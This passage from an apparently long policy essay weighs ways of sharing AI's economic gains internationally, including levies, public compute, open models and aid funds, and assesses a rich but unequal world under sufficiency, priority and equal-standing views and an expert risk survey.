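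Europe faces American pressure here too. In July 2026, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies through unfair fines and announced an investigation into its trade practices (CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). Interoperability rules may still be easier to defend than a tax, because American firms owe money only if they break the rules.

### Public compute, shared models and international funds

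Governments can also provide some of what platforms sell. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, propose treating AI as a commons, a resource that people govern together. They argue that a few companies in the Global North capture most of the value from AI, while workers in the South do much of the insecure work behind it. If AI replaced most workers, they would add a wealth tax and a basic income, but these would normally be national too.

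India has one of the largest public compute programmes in a developing country. Its government set aside about $1.2 billion over five years and has made some 38,000 AI chips available to researchers and startups for less than a dollar an hour. If the chips ran constantly and were shared equally, each Indian would get about 14 minutes of one chip's time a year. The chips are far too few to run a capable agent for everyone, but enough to build models for Indian languages that everyone can use.

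Models are easier to share than chips because they can be copied without taking them from anyone else. In 2025, Switzerland's public universities released Apertus, an open model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, along with the means to reproduce its training data. Anyone in Ghana can build on it, though it was well behind the most capable models when it came out.

Training data can cross borders in the same way. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation and 59 other signatories, including Anthropic and Google, set a goal of helping more than 3 billion people use AI in their own language within five years (Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026)). The text they signed, Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, calls for making language data that nobody owns "open to every builder". A startup in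 Kampala could then use the same Luganda recordings as Google. Google would probably still benefit more because it has more chips and customers, but Luganda speakers would gain whichever company used the recordings.

The goal comes with no budget of its own. Separately, the Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion over two years for AI in languages, health, education and farming, as Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B*, reported. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, has proposed a global fund to help developing countries build basic AI skills, data and computing power, with a target of $3 billion. Dividing each sum by the 800 million people in extreme poverty gives a sense of scale, even though most of this money would not go to them as cash:

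| Source of money | Amount | Per person in extreme poverty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation's AI pledge | $0.5 billion a year | $0.63 | Pledged for two years |
| OpenAI Foundation's 2026 grants | $1 billion | $1.25 | Approved, partly paid |
| UN fund | $3 billion, once | $3.75 | Target |
| 1% levy on $500 billion | $5 billion a year | $6.25 | Hypothetical |
| 20% levy on $500 billion | $100 billion a year | $125 | Hypothetical |
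| All foreign aid from the main donors in 2024 | $212 billion | $265 | Paid |

Cuts to ordinary aid could easily exceed everything that AI companies and foundations have committed so far. A 1% cut from the 2024 level would cost poorer countries about $2 billion a year, more than those commitments from the Gates and OpenAI foundations combined.

Sharing AI capability is politically easier than sharing money, because the donor can keep a copy of what it gives away. But a free model, like a guaranteed baseline agent or any other cheap tool, helps people do more for themselves without giving them a share of the profits if their work loses its value.

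### The case against sharing

Critics of redistribution worry most that it would discourage investment. Suppose a new AI project costs $1 billion and has a one-in-ten chance of returning $11 billion. Its average return is $1.1 billion, which is more than it costs. A 20% levy on profits would take $2 billion of the $10 billion profit if the project succeeded. The average return would fall to $0.9 billion, less than the project costs, and investors would stay away. If this delayed cheap medical advice by a few years, the world's poor might lose more than they gained from the levy.

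A better-designed levy would avoid most of that. If investors could deduct their losses on failed projects from the profits of successful ones, the average return in the example would be $1.08 billion and the project would go ahead. The Windfall Clause has even less effect on ordinary projects, because it takes nothing until profits are enormous. A company that signed could still find it harder to raise money than competitors that hadn't, so O'Keefe and colleagues made keeping signatories competitive one of the conditions a good clause must meet.

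Some economists object to taxing capital at all. A result by Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd implies that the best long-run tax on capital is zero, even if the government cares only about workers, because less investment eventually means lower wages. Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning later showed that this result often doesn't hold in the same models. The argument also depends on investment raising wages, so it would be much weaker if machines could do nearly all the work.

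Companies might respond to a levy by moving their profits, as many already do. The economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that 36% of the profits multinationals made outside their home countries in 2015 ended up in tax havens. A tax based on where customers live is much harder to avoid, because OpenAI can move a patent to Ireland but not its American users. This is a strong argument for taxes like the OECD's, but they work only if the governments of large markets agree to them. For now, the United States can block an agreement and punish countries that act alone.

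Money that does get through may end up with the wrong people. A World Bank study of countries that rely heavily on aid found that when payments arrived, deposits in foreign havens rose by an amount equal to about 7.5% of the aid. Equatorial Guinea's government received much larger sums from oil and did little for its people with them.

Donors can avoid some of this by paying people directly, often through their phones. In an experiment in rural Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,000 poor households. Neighbours who received nothing also became better off, because the recipients spent money at local businesses. Prices rose by only about 0.1%. But villagers with $125 each can't buy a power line or train a nurse unless somebody organises it, so some of the money would still have to go through governments, including bad ones.

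## How bad a rich but unequal world would be

Even if little of the money from AI crosses borders, most people could end up better off because AI makes many services cheaper. Whether that would be a catastrophe depends partly on what we compare it with, since the result might be better than today's world but still far worse than what the same technology could have produced.

### Three outcomes

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose economic influence but not wealth, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. They were mainly thinking of humanity losing out to AI systems. But in the platform scenario, the owners of AI and their top users gain the influence that everyone else loses, so some people would still direct the economy.

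Suppose the world had 100 people. Today the richest ten have an average income of $100,000, the other 90 have $10,000, and a year's food, housing and energy costs $6,000. AI then multiplies the incomes of the richest ten by ten:

| | Income of the ten | Income of the 90 | Cost of necessities | The 90's share of all income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $100,000 | $10,000 | $6,000 | 47% |
| All gain, unequally | $1,000,000 | $20,000 | $6,000 | 15% |
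| Most stagnate | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | $6,000 | 8% |
| Many lose access to necessities | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | $12,000 | 8% |

If everyone's income grows, or most people's incomes stagnate, the 90 people suffer relative disempowerment. If necessities double in price, they suffer absolute disempowerment, because each can then afford only five-sixths of what they need, even though nobody's income has fallen in dollars.

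Kulveit and colleagues describe how that might happen. AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and firms might stop making goods that use a lot of these because ordinary customers could no longer pay enough. Entertainment and advice could stay very cheap, so someone might have an excellent AI doctor but be unable to heat their home. There is little sign of this yet, beyond local fights over the electricity, water and land that data centres use.

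### Does it count as an existential catastrophe?

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He also thinks of it as a single decisive event in which humanity failed, and the platform scenario has no such event.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that this picture leaves out a slower route to catastrophe than the "decisive" hypothesis, in which an extremely capable AI causes a sudden disaster. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller harms gradually weaken societies until a further shock causes a collapse from which they cannot recover.

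Kasirzadeh illustrates the slower route with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake media and surveillance have destroyed much of the public's trust. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

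Extreme inequality is only one of the background conditions in this story. The existential catastrophe is the collapse, which the platform scenario does not include. Inequality could still make a collapse more likely, because people who distrust their government and have no savings may cope badly with a long blackout. But a richer world could afford more backup power and better defences, so it is unclear whether the overall risk would rise.

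Besides extinction and unrecoverable collapse, Ord's categories of existential catastrophe include unrecoverable dystopia, which is a closer match for entrenched inequality. In such a dystopia, civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". That description doesn't fit a world where most people's incomes have doubled, but it might fit one where most people could never again afford enough food or heating.

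Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers definitions that allow for intermediate cases. One asks how much of the future's expected value an event destroys, where expected value is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability. The loss is measured against what immediate, painless extinction would cost:

share lost = (value before − value after) / (value before − value if humanity went extinct)

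Greaves suggests that either a 50% or a 90% loss of the future's expected value would be a reasonable threshold for an existential catastrophe. Suppose the future is worth 100 before the gap opens, 0 if humanity goes extinct, and 40 if the gap is permanent. A gap that is certain to be permanent then destroys 60% of the value, which meets the 50% threshold but not the 90% one. If there is an even chance that the gap soon closes and the future recovers completely, the expected value is 70, and the 30% loss meets neither threshold.

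The answer therefore depends heavily on how long the gap lasts, and AI that enforces its owners' aims indefinitely would make a permanent gap more likely. It also depends on the figure of 40, which nobody can measure. Someone who cares mainly about how many people live comfortably might rate a rich but unequal future at 90, while someone who thinks domination spoils a life might rate it much lower.

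It is also unclear whether a failure to share AI's gains is an event. Greaves points out that if humanity never settled space, we would more naturally call that a non-event than a catastrophe, however much value was lost. The same could be true if companies and governments went a century without sharing the gains from AI. But Greaves also discusses a definition that compares the world's prospects at two dates, and a slow decline could count as a catastrophe under that definition.

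Kulveit and colleagues think that even relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss of human potential, because people could no longer use resources for their own ends. They imagine an economy that eventually devotes almost everything to computations no human understands or wants. Their conclusion is less convincing for the platform scenario, where the people in control might spend their money on medical research that helps everyone, or on luxuries such as private islands.

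An outcome can also be terrible without being existential. If 90% of people went short of necessities for 50 years and then recovered, humanity's long-term potential might be almost intact, but billions of people would have lived much worse lives.

### Having enough

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that economic equality has no value for its own sake. In his view, what matters is whether people have enough for a life they could reasonably find satisfying, according to a review of his book *On Inequality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He did not oppose policies that reduce inequality, and someone who agrees with him could still support taxing the richest ten people in the example to feed the other 90.

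On his view, how good or bad these outcomes are depends heavily on how much is enough. If $15,000 a year is enough, the outcome in which all gain unequally is a great success, because all 90 people reach that level. If $8,000 is enough, they already have enough today, and it makes no important difference whether their incomes double or stagnate. Either way, the outcome in which they can't afford necessities is very bad. The standard may also vary with a person's aims and circumstances, according to the summary of the view in *Is Harry Frankfurt’s ‘Doctrine of Sufficiency’ Sufficient?* (2016).

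The New Rambler Review's *Why Equality Matters* objects that deprived people often learn to be content with less. It also argues that what counts as enough is relative. AI could strengthen the second objection. If employers and landlords came to expect applicants to use a good AI agent, someone without one might no longer have enough, even on the same income. Unequal gains would then matter even to someone who cared only about whether people have enough.

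### Priority for the worse off

Derek Parfit (1991), in *Equality or priority*, set out a different view, on which benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He introduced it with Thomas Nagel's example of a parent who can give either a larger benefit to the better-off of two children or a smaller benefit to the worse-off one. A utilitarian would choose the larger benefit, but someone who gives priority to the worse off might choose the smaller one.

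Whether such an outcome is better than today depends heavily on how much priority the poor should get. We can use income, measured by what it buys at today's prices, as a proxy for how well people's lives go. The 90 people in the last row of the table then have the equivalent of $5,000 each. If we score outcomes by adding up the square roots of everyone's incomes, which gives some extra weight to the poor, this one scores about 35% higher than today because the gains of the ten outweigh the losses of the 90. If we add up logarithms instead, which counts every doubling of income equally, it scores lower than today. Someone who holds the priority view therefore needn't reject an economy that makes a few people rich while many go without.

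With either formula, the best of the three outcomes is the one in which all gain, followed by the one in which most stagnate. On Parfit's view, the outcome in which all gain is still better even if everyone already has enough, whereas Frankfurt's view then gives no strong reason to prefer it. But that outcome is still much worse than it needs to be, because the 90 receive only $900,000 of the $9.9 million rise in total income. If sharing more would not have reduced the total, someone who gives priority to the poor can strongly object to this outcome even though it made everyone richer.

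Parfit also raised the "levelling-down objection" to valuing equality for its own sake. Suppose a government destroyed the new wealth of the ten and gave nothing to anyone else. People who think equality is good in itself must say that this made the world better in at least one respect. On the priority view, it made the world better in no respect, because it helped nobody.

A ban on the best AI models would take something from top users without giving anyone else a better model. It could still help people with weaker agents in situations where people bargain with each other, as landlords and tenants do. In scientific research, it could amount to levelling down, leaving everyone worse off.

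### Equal standing

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that the point of equality is to end oppression, in which some people dominate, exploit or demean others, rather than to make everyone's income or luck the same. Rondel (2016) gives a similar reply to Frankfurt, suggesting that equality is most compelling as an idea about how people relate to each other.

In one version of the outcome in which all gain, a shopkeeper earns $20,000 but depends on a platform that can close the shop's account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. In another, the shopkeeper earns the same but can go to court, vote for better rules or move to a rival. On Anderson's view, the second version is much better, while on Frankfurt's and Parfit's views it is better only if the insecurity of the first makes the shopkeeper's life go worse.

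Someone who holds Anderson's view might even prefer stagnant incomes with strong rights to doubled incomes without them. The priority view could easily favour the doubled incomes, especially for someone who now lives on $3 a day. Equal standing is also almost impossible for people who can't afford necessities, since a person who needs food this week has to accept whatever terms the seller offers.

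Anderson wrote mainly about citizens of one democracy. Her view extends fairly naturally to a platform's foreign users, because they must follow its rules. It applies less well to an offline farmer who has no dealings with any AI company. Frankfurt's and Parfit's views apply to that farmer even without such a connection, so they give a clearer reason to send money abroad.

### What AI risk experts think

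Specialists in AI risk have rated unequal power and benefits about as severe a danger as AI-enabled weapons. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. In three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts answered anonymously, saw each other's ratings and reasons, and could then change their answers (the Delphi method).

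Saeri and colleagues defined one of the risks, "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", as AI concentrating power and resources among those who own or can use powerful systems, which is close to the platform scenario. Experts rated severity only for risks in their areas of expertise, and 80 listed this one. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030.

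| Measure | Result for power centralisation |
|---|---|
| Average severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.47 (the highest for any risk was 3.49) |
| Chance of catastrophic harm if current practices continue | 18% |
| Chance of catastrophic harm with pragmatic mitigations | 11% |
| Share of all experts who put it among their top three concerns | 23.5% |

Only weapons and cyberattacks appeared more often among the top three concerns, at 26.8%. This is good evidence that worry about concentrated power extends well beyond critics of the technology industry. It also suggests that experts think governments and companies could reduce the danger but would struggle to eliminate it.

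The 18% is an estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm, not of an existential catastrophe. Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, caused a global democratic collapse or cost more than $100 billion, which is less than 0.1% of annual world output. One expert, commenting on a separate risk about inequality and unemployment, noted that a million software engineers losing $100,000 each would reach the threshold, even if AI was going well for society as a whole.

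Experts may also have had different harms in mind. One justified a "severe" rating for power centralisation by describing how large AI companies could squeeze out startups and wipe out their investors' money. That loss would hardly affect a garment worker in Dhaka. If everyone gained, but unequally, there might be no financial loss, and the harm would appear only under headings such as democratic norms and human rights.

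The five-year period is too short to test whether a gap would become entrenched, because that could take decades. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their experts were not trained forecasters, that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophic harm, and they had no historical record to guide them on some risks, including power centralisation.

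The panel included few people from the countries most likely to be left behind. Of the 211 experts whose region the study lists, 79% were in North America or Europe, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two in Africa. A panel with more Africans might have worried more about who benefits, or been more impressed by what a cheap AI tutor could do.
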